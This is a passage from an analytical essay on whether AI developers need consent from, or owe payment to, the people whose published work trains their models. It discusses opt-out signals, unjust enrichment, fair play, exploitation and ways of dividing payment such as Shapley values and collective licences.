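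The timing is a bigger problem. A host who says nothing about a cleaning fee until midnight can't fairly charge £20 to everyone who stayed past ten. New terms might cover the pictures that the photographer uploads next week, but the platform needs a fresh agreement to apply them to the wedding picture he has already uploaded. His staying on the platform isn't enough to establish one. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, published by the Texas Law Review, finds that consumer contracts are a deficient way to license such material and proposes that American states use consumer protection law to require an opt-in.

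The person who accepted the platform's terms may not be the photographer. The designer Mantia (2024), in *Training AI*, points out that people constantly post things they don't own, and no one has to prove ownership first. If the bride uploads the picture, her agreement with the platform doesn't give the photographer's permission.

### A novel with a notice

Some authors forbid AI training on the copyright pages of their books. In *Don't train your model on my novel*, Brown, Lamb and Byl (2025) looked at the copyright pages of recent popular fiction on Amazon's Canadian site. They found a notice forbidding AI training in 29 of 187 bestsellers and 13 of 77 new releases, or about one book in six. One of the shortest, in Mila Finelli's *Empire of Temptation*, reads "nor may it be used to train AI".

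Brown and colleagues think these notices probably have no more legal force than an ordinary copyright line, and they quote a comparison with a "Keep off the grass" sign. But nobody can infer permission from an author who has printed a refusal. A missing notice doesn't imply permission either. *The Lost Night*, for example, came out in 2019, before authors had any reason to add one.

However, a refusal does not prove that the developer needed permission, because authors do not have the right to control every use of their work. Shannon Mae's *How to Hack a Hellhound* has a notice that forbids software to summarise any part of the novel in any medium. A librarian who uses software to write a two-line catalogue entry for it ignores Mae's wishes but does not wrong her. Someone who thinks that training is like reading can therefore accept that a notice shows the author did not consent, and still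 say that consent was never necessary.

### Norms of the setting

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, rejects the idea that information becomes free for any use once it is public. Her theory of contextual integrity could explain why using public information is sometimes wrong. It holds that information always passes between particular people in a particular setting, and that each setting has norms about who may pass on what, to whom and on what terms. Your doctor may tell a specialist how much you drink but may not tell your boss. Your neighbours can all see when you leave the house, but one who logged the times for a year and sold the list would be doing something wrong.

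On this view, the nurse shared her story under the norms of personal blogs in 2009. Readers might be moved by it, link to it or leave a comment. A company that uses it to train a commercial product moves it into a setting with different norms, and she can object to that even if she has no property right against training.

Fan fiction writers usually share their stories for free and expect others to do the same, which a company selling subscriptions doesn't do. That gives them a reason to object to scraping, even though they borrow other people's characters without asking. *FicSim* (2025), which introduces a dataset of fan fiction, reports dismay among fans who learned that web-crawl datasets contained their work. The researchers wrote to each author on the website Archive of Our Own, explained the project, and let authors withdraw at any time. Asking was evidently feasible for a small collection,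 though it would be much harder for a billion pages.

The usual reply is that publishing has always meant giving up control over what readers do. In *Key Facts Missing in the Creative Community’s Statement on Unlicensed AI Training*, Lisinska bases this reply on the freedom to learn, citing paintings in galleries and songs on the radio. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training* makes the legal version of the argument, that rightsholders have no right to control fair uses.

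This reply has considerable merit. If the people in a setting could bind everyone else by their norms, a company could publish its accounts for admirers only and complain when a journalist analysed them. Nissenbaum herself presumes in favour of settled norms, but accepts a new practice if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Authors do keep some control over what they publish, however. A film studio, for example, still needs a novelist's permission to adapt her book. The norms of the setting give the nurse and the fan writers a reasonable complaint, but they give much less support to a complaint about the use of a press release or a thriller on sale to the public.

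### Asking first or waiting for objections

Developers could ask people before training on their work and proceed only if they agree (opt-in), or they could proceed unless someone objects (opt-out). Mantia quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who thinks it "fair for public data to be excluded on an opt-out basis". European Union law takes a similar approach. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) explains that the law lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for data unless the rightsholder has reserved that use, usually in a machine-readable form for material online.

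The most common form is robots.txt, a text file that website owners have used since the 1990s to tell crawlers (programs that collect pages) where they may not go. An owner who wants to keep OpenAI out names its crawler, GPTBot, and disallows the whole site. Newer systems add a line such as "ai-train=no", which refuses training but still allows search. Crawlers can ignore all of these requests. The requests also leave the decision to whoever runs the website, which was also the weakness of McIntyre's camera ban.

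An opt-out would be fairly close to the chairman's question if objecting were as easy as raising a hand. In October 2026 Lawenda checked about 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found that the share refusing training ranged from 0.7 per cent in Germany to 3.8 per cent in the Czech Republic. The other 96 per cent or more had not necessarily agreed. When a hosting company had switched the refusal on for its customers, 60 to 95 per cent of their sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1 per cent when owners had to switch it on themselves.

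A single shop-building platform, Shoptet, accounted for 78 per cent of the Czech refusals. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", because the platform's choice is treated as the owner's. A shopkeeper in Brno may be refusing AI training without having thought about it. The nurse in Leeds would like to refuse but has never heard of robots.txt. Artists have the same problem. *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use* (Hingle, 2026) describes a survey of 203 professional artists in which 75 per cent wanted to block AI crawlers. Research suggests that only a fraction do so, even on platforms that offer the option.

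Those who do object often do so in ways that developers overlook. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined samples of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion links to captioned images. They estimate that about 122 million of the images with English captions carry some kind of copyright notice. Such a notice is weak evidence of refusal because it doesn't refer to training. Website terms are clearer evidence. Of the images they checked from the 50 most common web domains, 60 per cent came from sites whose terms forbid scraping.

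German courts have spent years considering whether an objection written in ordinary language counts. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, which compiles image datasets, over a picture on an agency's website. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeal court accepted that the agency could object on his behalf, but said it was disputed whether ordinary language is machine-readable. Germany's highest civil court had not ruled by October 2026, according to Lawenda. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* argues that opt-outs need a common vocabulary before they can work reliably. Such a vocabulary wouldn't solve the problem of copies, however. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* points out that a creator who blocks crawlers on her own website can do nothing about copies of her picture on other people's sites.

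Opt-out lets developers use the work of people who would have refused but didn't know how, while opt-in makes them miss the work of people who would happily have agreed but never received the request. Across the whole web, developers could miss a great deal of data under opt-in, unless collective licences let one body answer for many creators. But if permission is needed at all, developers should have to do the asking, because they are the ones who want something. An opt-out makes more sense as a courtesy to people whose permission the developer didn't need.

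### Too late for this model

An opt-out works only before training. A site owner can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers not to fetch a page, but a crawler may have copied the page years ago into an archive that many developers use. A 2026 workshop report from the RFC Editor, which publishes technical standards for the internet, notes that people state their preferences when a crawler visits, but the developer they want to reach is often someone else who uses the data later.

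After training, the nurse's post also can't simply be deleted from the model. It changed a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and millions of later texts changed the same weights again. If she objects now, the developer can leave her post out of the next model's training data, but to be sure of a model that had never learned from it, the developer would have to train one without it. Her words may also have influenced text that the old model generated and that developers then used to train newer ones. An opt-out form that appears after the model does can keep the post itself out of future training data, but it doesn't undo the use already made of it.

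### Grimes, but not with Adele

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) argues that even asking before training gives creators too little choice. A musician asked only about training must either accept everything anyone may later do with the model or give up even the uses she might have liked. The paper proposes asking creators again whenever a user requests something.

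In their example, a user wants to hear Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. One program identifies the song and the singer, and another looks them up in a registry where rightsholders have recorded what they allow. Grimes lets people use her voice with their own original music but not with other people's songs, so the system refuses and suggests a change. The song isn't in the registry, which the system also treats as a lack of permission. Creators can change or withdraw their conditions, and they can be paid each time the system uses their work.

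This would be a real improvement for Greg Rutkowski, who complained that people typed his name into prompts. It would do little for the nurse, because nobody is likely to ask a chatbot to write like her. Hutiri and colleagues, who all work at Sony AI, admit that no one can consent on behalf of a whole genre, so a request for "a sad piano ballad" would name nobody whose permission the system could check. They also expect famous artists to gain most, and acknowledge that many creators reject AI in their field on any terms. The registry governs what a model may do with a song, so developers would still have to settle separately whether they may train on it.

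### What 90 per cent can show

Most people seem to want developers to ask permission before training on people's work. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (November 2026), Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 people who work on AI, in universities or industry, and 212 members of the public. They report that 64 per cent of the practitioners and 90 per cent of the public opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent. Only 4 per cent of the public were in favour, compared with 31 per cent of the practitioners.

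The question was whether companies should be able to train on "publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Some people may have been thinking of novels and others of their holiday photographs. The question didn't mention copyright, who would have to consent, or what people would give up if companies had to ask.

The respondents were also not a random sample. Loakman and Lin recruited them in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. Most were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30 per cent of the public group worked in technology. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes these 212 people, and the figure for any country could be quite different. The gap between the two groups is large, though, and Loakman and Lin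 suggest that practitioners may find licensing burdensome and have careers that benefit from easy access to data.

The tacit consent argument depends partly on what people take an action to mean. Entering the terminal in Barbados counts as agreeing to a search because the sign makes that plain to everyone. If most people who post online think that companies still need to ask them, posting doesn't mean agreeing to training, and a developer can't treat it as consent. Even a rough survey is some evidence about what posting means, though only for 2025. If 90 per cent of novelists thought that critics should ask permission before reviewing them, critics still wouldn't have to. Likewise, a survey can't settle whether developers need consent or whether training without it is wrong.

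## Can something be owed even if nothing was stolen?

Even if training on published work isn't theft and developers needed nobody's consent, authors might still have a claim to payment. If a bank puts £500 into your account by mistake, you have to give it back, although you did nothing wrong. You owe the money because you have it and have no good reason to keep it.

But the bank lost £500, while Andrea Bartz still has her novel. Whether she has a claim like the bank's depends on when a gain creates a debt.

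### Three ways to gain from someone else

Lawyers call the bank's claim unjust enrichment. A claimant has to show that someone gained, that the gain came at the claimant's expense, and that keeping it without paying would be unjust. *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, 2025) applies the idea to AI and distinguishes three kinds of gain to explain the last requirement.

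| Kind of gain | Example | What the person who gains owes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful | A man poisons his grandfather to inherit his estate | Everything he got by it |
| Rightful | A homeowner's security cameras also protect the houses next door | Nothing |
| Unjust | A doctor treats a stranger who has fainted in the street | The usual fee for the treatment |

The neighbours owe nothing because the homeowner knew the cameras would help them and installed them without asking for money. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan call this a waiver, which makes the benefit an implicit gift. The doctor did not waive her fee by not discussing it, because the patient was unconscious and might have died. An Arkansas court reasoned this way in 1907 when it awarded payment to two physicians who had operated on an unconscious man thrown from a streetcar. Such a patient, or his estate, owes the going rate for the work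 rather than the value of his life, even if the treatment fails.

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan doubt that training is wrongful enrichment, because they think training itself copies nothing. They add that the penalties for wrongful enrichment could make AI too expensive to develop. This expense is a reason to want lower penalties, but it doesn't show that training isn't wrongful.

The gain is rightful only if developers paid creators or creators waived payment. Most creators received nothing, so the question is whether they waived payment. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think they didn't, partly for reasons also given against tacit consent: somebody else may have put the work online, and creators of older work couldn't have foreseen this use. They add that an author who publishes a book doesn't give up payment for every profitable use of it, especially one that could put her out of business. They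 conclude that developers may use the work without permission but must pay for it.

### A right to be paid but not to refuse

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways the law can protect what people have. Under a property rule, nobody may use your van unless you agree, and you name the price. Under a liability rule, your neighbour may use it without your agreement but must pay a price a court sets.

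Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan want a liability rule for training. They argue that negotiating with millions of creators would cost too much, and that training had already happened before anyone understood what a licence was worth. They also think copyright law can lead only to extremes. If training infringes copyright, injunctions and damages could end generative AI, and if it is fair use, creators get nothing. Under their proposal, a court would base the award on the bargain that developers and creators would have struck. Since no developer would agree to a price that made training impossible, the award could not be that high.

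This is generous to developers. Unlike the doctor, who couldn't ask her patient about money, Anthropic could ask publishers and had begun to. If developers who never ask pay no more than those who do, they have little reason to ask. There is also a middle ground between ruining developers and charging them nothing, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its pirated books and stayed in business. A liability rule makes more sense for the open web, where a developer can't negotiate with the owners of a billion pages.

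Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's scheme also does nothing for authors who would rather refuse than be paid. An author who prints a notice against AI training would be paid but could not refuse. *Consent and Compensation* (Pasquale and Sun, 2024) proposes a mixture. Creators who object and document an infringement could make AI companies remove their works from their databases. A levy on the companies would pay the other creators, except where a company already had a licence. Whether paying an author without letting her refuse wrongs her depends on whether she had a right to refuse. Someone who thinks Shoemaker was right to reject a right against training could still accept a right to payment.

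Treating the debt as payment for a service also helps because creators often can't find out whether a developer used their work, or what difference it made. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan say a creator needn't prove that her work improved the model, just as the doctor gets her fee whether or not the patient recovers. This is a good answer to the complaint that removing *The Lost Night* from a library of millions would change nothing. But they also say it is enough that creators made their work available and that developers wanted work of that kind. That goes too far, because a doctor who only stood in the crowd, ready to help, can't bill the patient. A novelist should have to show that the developer probably used her book, though a court could fairly accept weak evidence if the developer keeps its training data secret.

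They also treat professionals and amateurs differently. A passer-by who gives first aid can't claim a fee, because we assume he meant to help for free. Courts could likewise award payment to novelists and reporters but little or nothing to bloggers, which would keep the total manageable. The comparison is unfair to the nurse in Leeds who wrote about her father's last winter. The passer-by meant to help the patient he treated, but she meant to share her story with readers and never offered a developer anything.

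An American court might refuse to hear any of these claims. Unjust enrichment is a matter of state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state claims that merely repeat a copyright claim. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan answer by dividing the process into stages. They leave the copying of books into a dataset, and the output of the finished model, to copyright law. They say that training does not copy, distribute or adapt a work, and that the resulting model is more like a new author than a new book. On their account, a claim about training would therefore protect creators' labour rather than the rights that copyright covers. They are encouraged by a case that the lyrics website Genius brought against Google. Genius lost, but on their reading only because it had worded its complaint badly.

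A lost case is weak support, and the division into stages is also doubtful. Anthropic's engineers made a working copy of each book they chose, then a tokenised copy for the model to train on. If a court counts those copies as part of training, the claim falls under copyright again. This matters much less to the moral question, because a statute can bar a claim from court even if something is owed.

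### Jones and the well

The more serious problem is that the lack of a waiver doesn't create a debt by itself. Suppose the homeowner had no idea that her cameras protected the houses next door. She can't have waived a payment she never thought of, yet the neighbours still owe her nothing. In one way, a novel is also more like the cameras than like the doctor's treatment. The doctor worked for the patient, while Bartz wrote *The Lost Night* for her readers and would have written it even if Anthropic had never existed.

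But unlike the neighbours, who just stayed at home, Anthropic went out and got the books. Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether this difference matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* traces the debate to H. L. A. Hart, who argued in 1955 that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, under which anyone who accepts the benefits of a just cooperative scheme must do a fair share of the work, even if the scheme could manage without them.

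Robert Nozick thought this would let other people put us in their debt whenever they liked. In his example, your 364 neighbours set up a public address system and take turns to spend a day playing records and telling stories over it. You sometimes open the window and enjoy it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick says you don't have to take it, especially if you would rather have had no broadcasts than give up a day for them. He also says people can't throw books into your house and then demand money for them.

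Simmons (1979) replies in *The Principle of Fair Play* that Nozick's listener has only received a benefit, whereas fair play binds people who accept one. To accept a benefit, you must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. In his example, a neighbourhood votes to dig a well because the tap water has turned yellow. Jones votes against it and refuses to contribute. Once the others have dug and paid for the well, he takes some water every night, knowing that nobody will miss it. He never consented to the scheme and his neighbours have lost nothing, but he plainly owes them his share.

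Developers are much more like Jones than like Nozick's listener. An Anthropic co-founder downloaded a copy of *The Lost Night* in a pirated collection, and the company later bought and scanned another. Scraping is deliberate too, since somebody has to write the program. Some philosophers, notably George Klosko, hold that people can owe a share even for benefits they never accepted, if the benefits are important enough. The argument against developers doesn't depend on Klosko being right, because they meet Simmons's stricter test. A developer might still say that it would rather have done without a particular novel than pay for it. Nozick's listener can say that about the broadcasts, but Jones can't say it about water he chose to take.

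Fair play requires a joint enterprise in which people carry burdens for one another, and it is less clear that training data came from one. Most novelists never joined such an enterprise. Simmons points out that if some scheme makes you rich and you buy your friends expensive presents, your friends owe the scheme's other members nothing. Wikipedia fits better, because its contributors give their time under shared rules and permit reuse on conditions such as giving credit. A developer that takes the articles and ignores the conditions benefits from the contributors' work without doing its part.

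The book trade is also a kind of scheme. Readers pay for new books, writers don't copy one another's, and this restraint helps fund the next ones. Fair play therefore explains well why downloading a pirate library is wrong, and it gives some support to the complaint by Shoemaker's imaginary illustrator that Midjourney was free-riding on his work. It gives weaker grounds for objecting to the second-hand copy of *The Lost Night*, because Anthropic did what the trade's rules require of any buyer. Fair play can explain why people should follow the rules of a scheme they benefit from, but it is much harder to use it to show that the rules should have required more.

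### Worse off than what?

The same facts can support a charge of exploitation. A retired poet might have lost no income to AI and enjoy using a chatbot to plan her garden. She would be no worse off than if the model had never existed, and probably a little better off. Could its developer still have exploited her?

Most philosophers think something can be owed even if nothing was stolen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, and the victim may still benefit. Suppose a hiker is dying of thirst in the desert, and a passer-by sells him some water for $1,000. The sale saves his life, so he is better off than with no sale but worse off than after a fair one. Similarly, even if a developer shows that a poet would have had nothing without the model, the poet may still have less than she should have had.

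It is difficult to say how much the poet should have received. Dividing the gains equally won't work as a general rule. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, he gets about 99.9 per cent of the total gain from the sale, yet the seller is the one taking advantage. So the fact that a developer makes billions while the poet gets nothing doesn't by itself prove exploitation.

Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a standard book on the subject, proposed a different test. A fair price is what something would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side takes advantage of the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. A shop that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 during a blizzard has probably taken unfair advantage, even if customers gladly pay.

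When developers first collected the poet's work, she didn't know that it had any value to them, so they benefited from her ignorance. In Wertheimer's market, she would know, and developers would have to compete for her poems. But she would also have to compete with millions of other people whose writing would do almost as well, so the price of one poem might be tiny. By this test, the developers could have exploited her, but perhaps only by pennies. Kuyumcuoğlu reports in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Ruth Sample, another philosopher of exploitation, considers the market standard too conservative. Sample's worry applies here, because millions of people selling separately are in a weak position even when the market works perfectly.

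The test also assumes that the poet has a right to sell. If training is like reading, the fair price for it is zero, since nobody pays authors for permission to learn from them. We can use Wertheimer's market to price a right once we know that she has it, but not to determine whether she has it.

Developers can also argue that they were free to build nothing, which would have left the poet with neither money nor a chatbot, so building something she likes can't be worse. This defence relies on what philosophers call the nonworseness claim, that a deal can't be morally worse than no deal if both sides benefit, both agree, no third party suffers, and the stronger side was free to walk away. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* notes that Wertheimer himself rejected it. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't protect developers, because the poet never agreed to anything. *Exploitation's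 Grounding Problem* argues that many cases of supposed exploitation aren't wrong, because the people involved gave valid consent. That argument doesn't protect developers either, since the poet, unlike the customer who chose to buy the shovel in the blizzard, gave no consent.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses cases in which the person used makes no choice. In one, someone sells photographs of a person without their knowledge. In another, from Joel Feinberg, a driver follows a stranger's taillights through thick fog. The driver benefits without asking, and nobody thinks he should pay for it. Critics of AI companies think training is like selling the photographs, while the companies' defenders think it is like following the taillights.

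### When following taillights costs money

Defenders can point out that everyone gains from other people's published work. A plumber learns to solder from a free video and then earns a living partly by soldering. A teacher builds a career on explaining novels she didn't write. If every such gain created a debt, we would all owe money to thousands of strangers. Critics therefore need to say what makes the developer's gain different.

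Someone who thinks that Google owes authors nothing for helping readers to find their books can't condemn AI training for its scale alone. Google copied millions of books for its search service, and, as Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan note, an American court found this to be fair use.

Making a profit doesn't prove that AI developers owe anything either, because the plumber makes a profit too. Profit shows that there is money to share, but not who should get a share. Needing an enormous amount of writing also doesn't prove that developers owe something for it, because novelists need other people's novels, and hardly anyone could write one without having read any. Developers need electricity too, and electricity companies can charge for it because they own it. Whether authors own anything comparable is the point in dispute.

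Substitution is a more promising basis for a debt. Pasquale and Sun observe that search engines have traditionally sent people to the original work, while AI systems tend to offer a replacement and don't cite what it resembles. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites research finding that online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT appeared, and those for image creation by 17 per cent after image generators did. It seems especially unfair to use people's work without payment to build the thing that replaces them. However, a young novelist who learned suspense from *The Lost Night* may also take some of Bartz's readers, and she owes Bartz nothing. A debt based on substitution would also leave out the retired poet, who has no job to lose.

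A better approach is to ask why ordinary borrowing is free. Readers don't have to pay each time they learn from a book, because it was written for them. Other writers don't have to pay either, partly because most of them also produce work that others can learn from. Bartz learned from earlier thrillers, and later writers can learn from hers.

Developers don't fit either description very well. Few authors wrote for them, and they take from nearly everyone at once, so scale, profit and substitution matter more here. Scale makes the imbalance enormous, profit lets the developer afford to correct it, and substitution makes it worse by driving out the people who produce new work. This argument for payment is strongest for working writers and artists whose work a developer deliberately sought out for a product that competes with them. It is weaker for the poet, and weaker still for a company whose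 press release ended up in the training data.

Developers can reply that they give something back, since many writers find chatbots useful. This is a fair point, and it is strongest for a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to use. It is much weaker for one that charges writers a subscription, because selling writers a product made with their work doesn't settle a debt to them.

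## Could each contributor be paid what they are owed?

Suppose a developer accepts that it owes people for training on their work and offers to pay. Andrea Bartz would want to know how much, and so would the nurse in Leeds whose blog post about her father went into the same model. An Australian parliamentary committee has backed payment for creators, but Bansal (2026) points out in *AI is learning from creators’ work* that the hard question of how much to pay is still open.

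The simplest method is to pay by length. A novel of 100,000 words comes to about 130,000 tokens. If the developer trained on 10 trillion tokens and sets aside $10 billion for the people who wrote them, the novel makes up about 13 billionths of the whole, and its share is

130,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 × $10,000,000,000 = $130

At the same rate, the nurse gets 80 cents for a post of 800 tokens. A man who wrote two million tokens arguing about football on a forum every night for ten years gets $2,000.

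Few people would think the football fan deserves fifteen times as much as the novelist. The novelist probably worked harder on each sentence, developers wanted her sentences more, and she was trying to earn a living from them. These are separate reasons for paying her more, and they lead to different sums.

### A fee, a share or a loss

Real licence fees for books are much higher than $130. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins began offering authors $2,500 each for a three-year licence to train on some of its older titles, and kept another $2,500 per title for itself. Newspapers sell in bulk. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times between $20 million and $25 million a year, according to the Wall Street Journal. (The roughly $3,100 per title that Anthropic is paying, by Veltman's account in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026),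 settles a claim about pirated copies, so it isn't a licence fee.)

Developers can't pay the HarperCollins price of $5,000 per book for all their training text. Ten trillion tokens is as much text as 77 million novels, which would cost about $385 billion at that price. Developers pay $5,000 per book only for books they have picked out.

It is also unclear what the fees are for. The law professor Matthew Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that many of these deals are partly or mainly about access. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so it could never have sued OpenAI or Google for copying them, yet both companies paid it for a reliable feed. News publishers have sold access to their paywalled articles and the right to show summaries to users. Such fees may be a poor measure of what training alone is worth. Prices also depend on the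 law, because a developer that expects to win in court has less reason to pay.

An author could instead take a share of the profit, which is closer to restitution. The $130 above assumes that the writers get the whole $10 billion. If half the credit belongs to engineers and chips, the novel's share falls to $65. If the developer has yet to make a profit, the share falls to nothing, even though millions of people may be using the model. A licence fee is owed whether or not the developer makes a profit, but an author with a share does better if the model later becomes very profitable.

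The economist Joshua Gans proposes basing payment on the creator's loss. Under his plan, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Involuntary Credit*, developers could train on anything without asking. Creators whose losses passed a threshold could then claim the profits they would have made had the AI never existed, minus what they actually made. Brinsa objects that a novelist whose income has collapsed would have to hire an expert to prove it before receiving anything.

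More fundamentally, Gans's formula measures displacement, not the use of anyone's work. A thriller writer whose books no developer used might lose as many readers as Bartz. The formula would also leave out the retired poet. It may be a good way to help people whom AI has put out of work, but it doesn't measure what developers owe for training.

### Three authors and a model worth 90

The developers' point that a model would be no worse without *The Lost Night* is an argument for paying much less than any of these sums. It measures what a work contributed by subtraction:

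contribution = value of the model − value of the same model trained without the work

Sag puts this at approximately zero for any single book or social media post. Nobody could measure it directly for a novel. A developer would have to train the whole model twice, once with the book and once without. Two training runs that start from different random weights differ slightly even when the data is identical, and that difference would probably hide the effect of one missing book.

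There are exceptions, such as the only website that explains how to repair a certain 1970s knitting machine. A model that never saw the site may be unable to help with the repair. But thousands of novels can teach a model how to end a chapter on a threat. Nearly all authors produce work that overlaps with other people's, so the subtraction gives them almost nothing.

Measuring each author's contribution by how much value the model would lose without their work can give the wrong answer. In a small example, Asha, Ben and Chloe each write thrillers. A model trained on one author's work is worth nothing, and a model trained on the work of any two, or all three, is worth 90. Without Asha's work the model would still be worth 90, so by this measure she contributed nothing. The same is true of Ben and Chloe, even though there would be no model worth 90 if all three were left out.

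In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a way of dividing the value that avoids this. Imagine the authors joining one at a time, and credit each with whatever the model gains when they arrive. There are six possible orders. The first to join always adds nothing, the second adds 90, and the third adds nothing. Asha comes second in two of the six orders, so her average is

(90 + 90 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 30

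Ben and Chloe get 30 each for the same reason, and the three shares add up to 90. This average is called the Shapley value.

The Shapley value also corrects the opposite mistake of crediting contributors with more than there is to share. A model needs both data and chips to be worth anything, so removing either one loses the full 90. Subtraction therefore credits the authors as a group with 90 and the chip supplier with another 90, twice the total. The Shapley value gives each of them 45.

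A developer that could have done without *The Lost Night* may still owe Bartz something, because it could say the same to every author in turn. But the Shapley value also has a weakness, because it depends on who counts as one contributor. Suppose Asha and Ben sign with a publisher that licenses their books only as a pair, so that the contributors are now the publisher and Chloe. Whichever of them joins first, the publisher adds 90 and Chloe adds nothing. Her share drops from 30 to zero, though she wrote the same book and the model learned the same things from it.

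This is a realistic description of bargaining, and it helps to explain why developers pay news conglomerates and not freelancers. It is much less convincing as an account of what a developer owes Chloe, since a contract between two other writers and their publisher shouldn't cancel a debt to her. Anyone who wants to use Shapley values to settle moral debts must first decide, on non-mathematical grounds, that each author counts separately.

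The method also takes far too much computation to apply exactly. It requires comparing models trained on every possible group of authors, and there are eight groups for three authors, counting the empty one, and more than a billion for thirty. In practice one has to estimate, or treat a few big collections as the contributors, which brings back Chloe's problem.

### Tracing an output to its sources

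Another approach bases payment on what the model produces. When a user asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper, software would trace the story to the training texts that shaped it, and their authors would divide the fee. Researchers call this tracing data attribution.

Matching text is the easiest thing to find. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, compares a model's answer with trillions of tokens of training data and finds word-for-word matches within seconds. It needs the complete training data, which most companies keep secret. A match also doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, because the same phrase may appear in many books. And if the lighthouse story takes its structure from Bartz's writing but none of her sentences, the tool won't detect her influence.

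Software can also look for works similar to the output in style or content. A 2024 essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends paying for outputs in some way like this, but acknowledges that so many singers imitate Taylor Swift that the hundred recordings most similar to a generated "Taylor Swift" song might include 99 by her imitators. A system that paid by similarity would then give the imitators nearly all the money.

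A third family of methods estimates whether a text's small effect on the weights during training made a given answer more or less probable. In work presented in 2025, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google used a method of this kind on a model with 8 billion weights and 160 billion tokens of training data. When the model stated a fact, the method was the best they tested at finding texts that had influenced the answer, but ordinary keyword search was better at finding texts that contained the fact. The writer who reported a fact and the writer whose text influenced the answer were often different people, and it isn't obvious which of them the developer should pay.

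Their training data was about a sixtieth the size of the 10 trillion tokens in the example above. Sag wrote in November 2025 that current technology cannot trace which works an AI system uses, or to what extent. This slightly overstates the problem, because the tools can catch near-copies and sometimes find influential passages. But he seems to be right when it comes to dividing money among millions of writers. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, from 2026, still lists "unresolved technical limits of machine-learning systems" among the obstacles to such payments in Europe.

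### Who would get a cheque?

Most proposals for paying creators avoid these measurements and settle for a rougher rule. They differ a good deal in whom they leave out.

| Scheme | Novelist who kept her rights | Journalist whose employer owns the articles | Blogger or forum writer | Author who died in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Paid if a developer wants the book | Paid only if the contract promises a share | Almost never paid | Heirs paid if they hold the rights and a developer finds them |
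| Collective licence | Paid if she joins | As above | Usually outside the scheme | Heirs paid if they join |
| Learnright | Paid if she registers and someone buys | As above | Would have to register | Heirs would have to register |
| Levy | Paid | Paid if the law sends money to creators directly | Share may be too small to send | Depends on whether the law includes heirs |

Individual licences already exist, and the Copyright Alliance keeps a long list of them as evidence that the market works. Licensing the entire web this way is impractical. Sag calculates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3. But a developer that can't find a million bloggers can still find HarperCollins, so the difficulty of paying bloggers doesn't justify failing to pay for books.

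Even when a developer pays, the money may not reach the writer. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that authors who have transferred their copyright may get nothing extra, under their contract or the law, when the new owner licenses the work. A University of Amsterdam paper makes a similar complaint about licensing under European law, as Rijo (2026) reports in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. Forum writers are in the same position, since Google and OpenAI have agreements with Reddit rather than with the users who wrote the posts.

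### Samuelson's doubts about collective licences

In a collective licence, one organisation grants permission to use many works and divides the proceeds. Radio stations pay for songs this way. A Swedish music society announced a collective licence for AI in September 2025, and British licensing bodies have planned another. Mondaq's *UK's Collective Licensing Initiative Aims to Harmonize AI and Copyright Law* describes the British licence as covering books, journals and magazines whose owners opt in. It would help British authors in Bartz's position, but not the nurse.

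Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, assessed the idea of paying each contributor in *PNAS* in July 2026. She thinks the transaction costs are prohibitive, according to *At the boundary*, an introduction to her article by Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026). Large publishers may reach agreements on their own, but individual authors can't without some intervention.

Samuelson had explained many of the difficulties in a talk the previous November. Ownership records for web pages are poor. If a publishing contract doesn't mention AI, it is unclear whether the author or the publisher holds the training rights. Authors may have the rights but not the files that developers need. A new duty to pay would also burden start-ups, while companies that had already trained their models got the same material free. With billions of works, she said, sending everyone 50 cents, "or even $50", would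 cost a great deal, according to the transcript, Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026).

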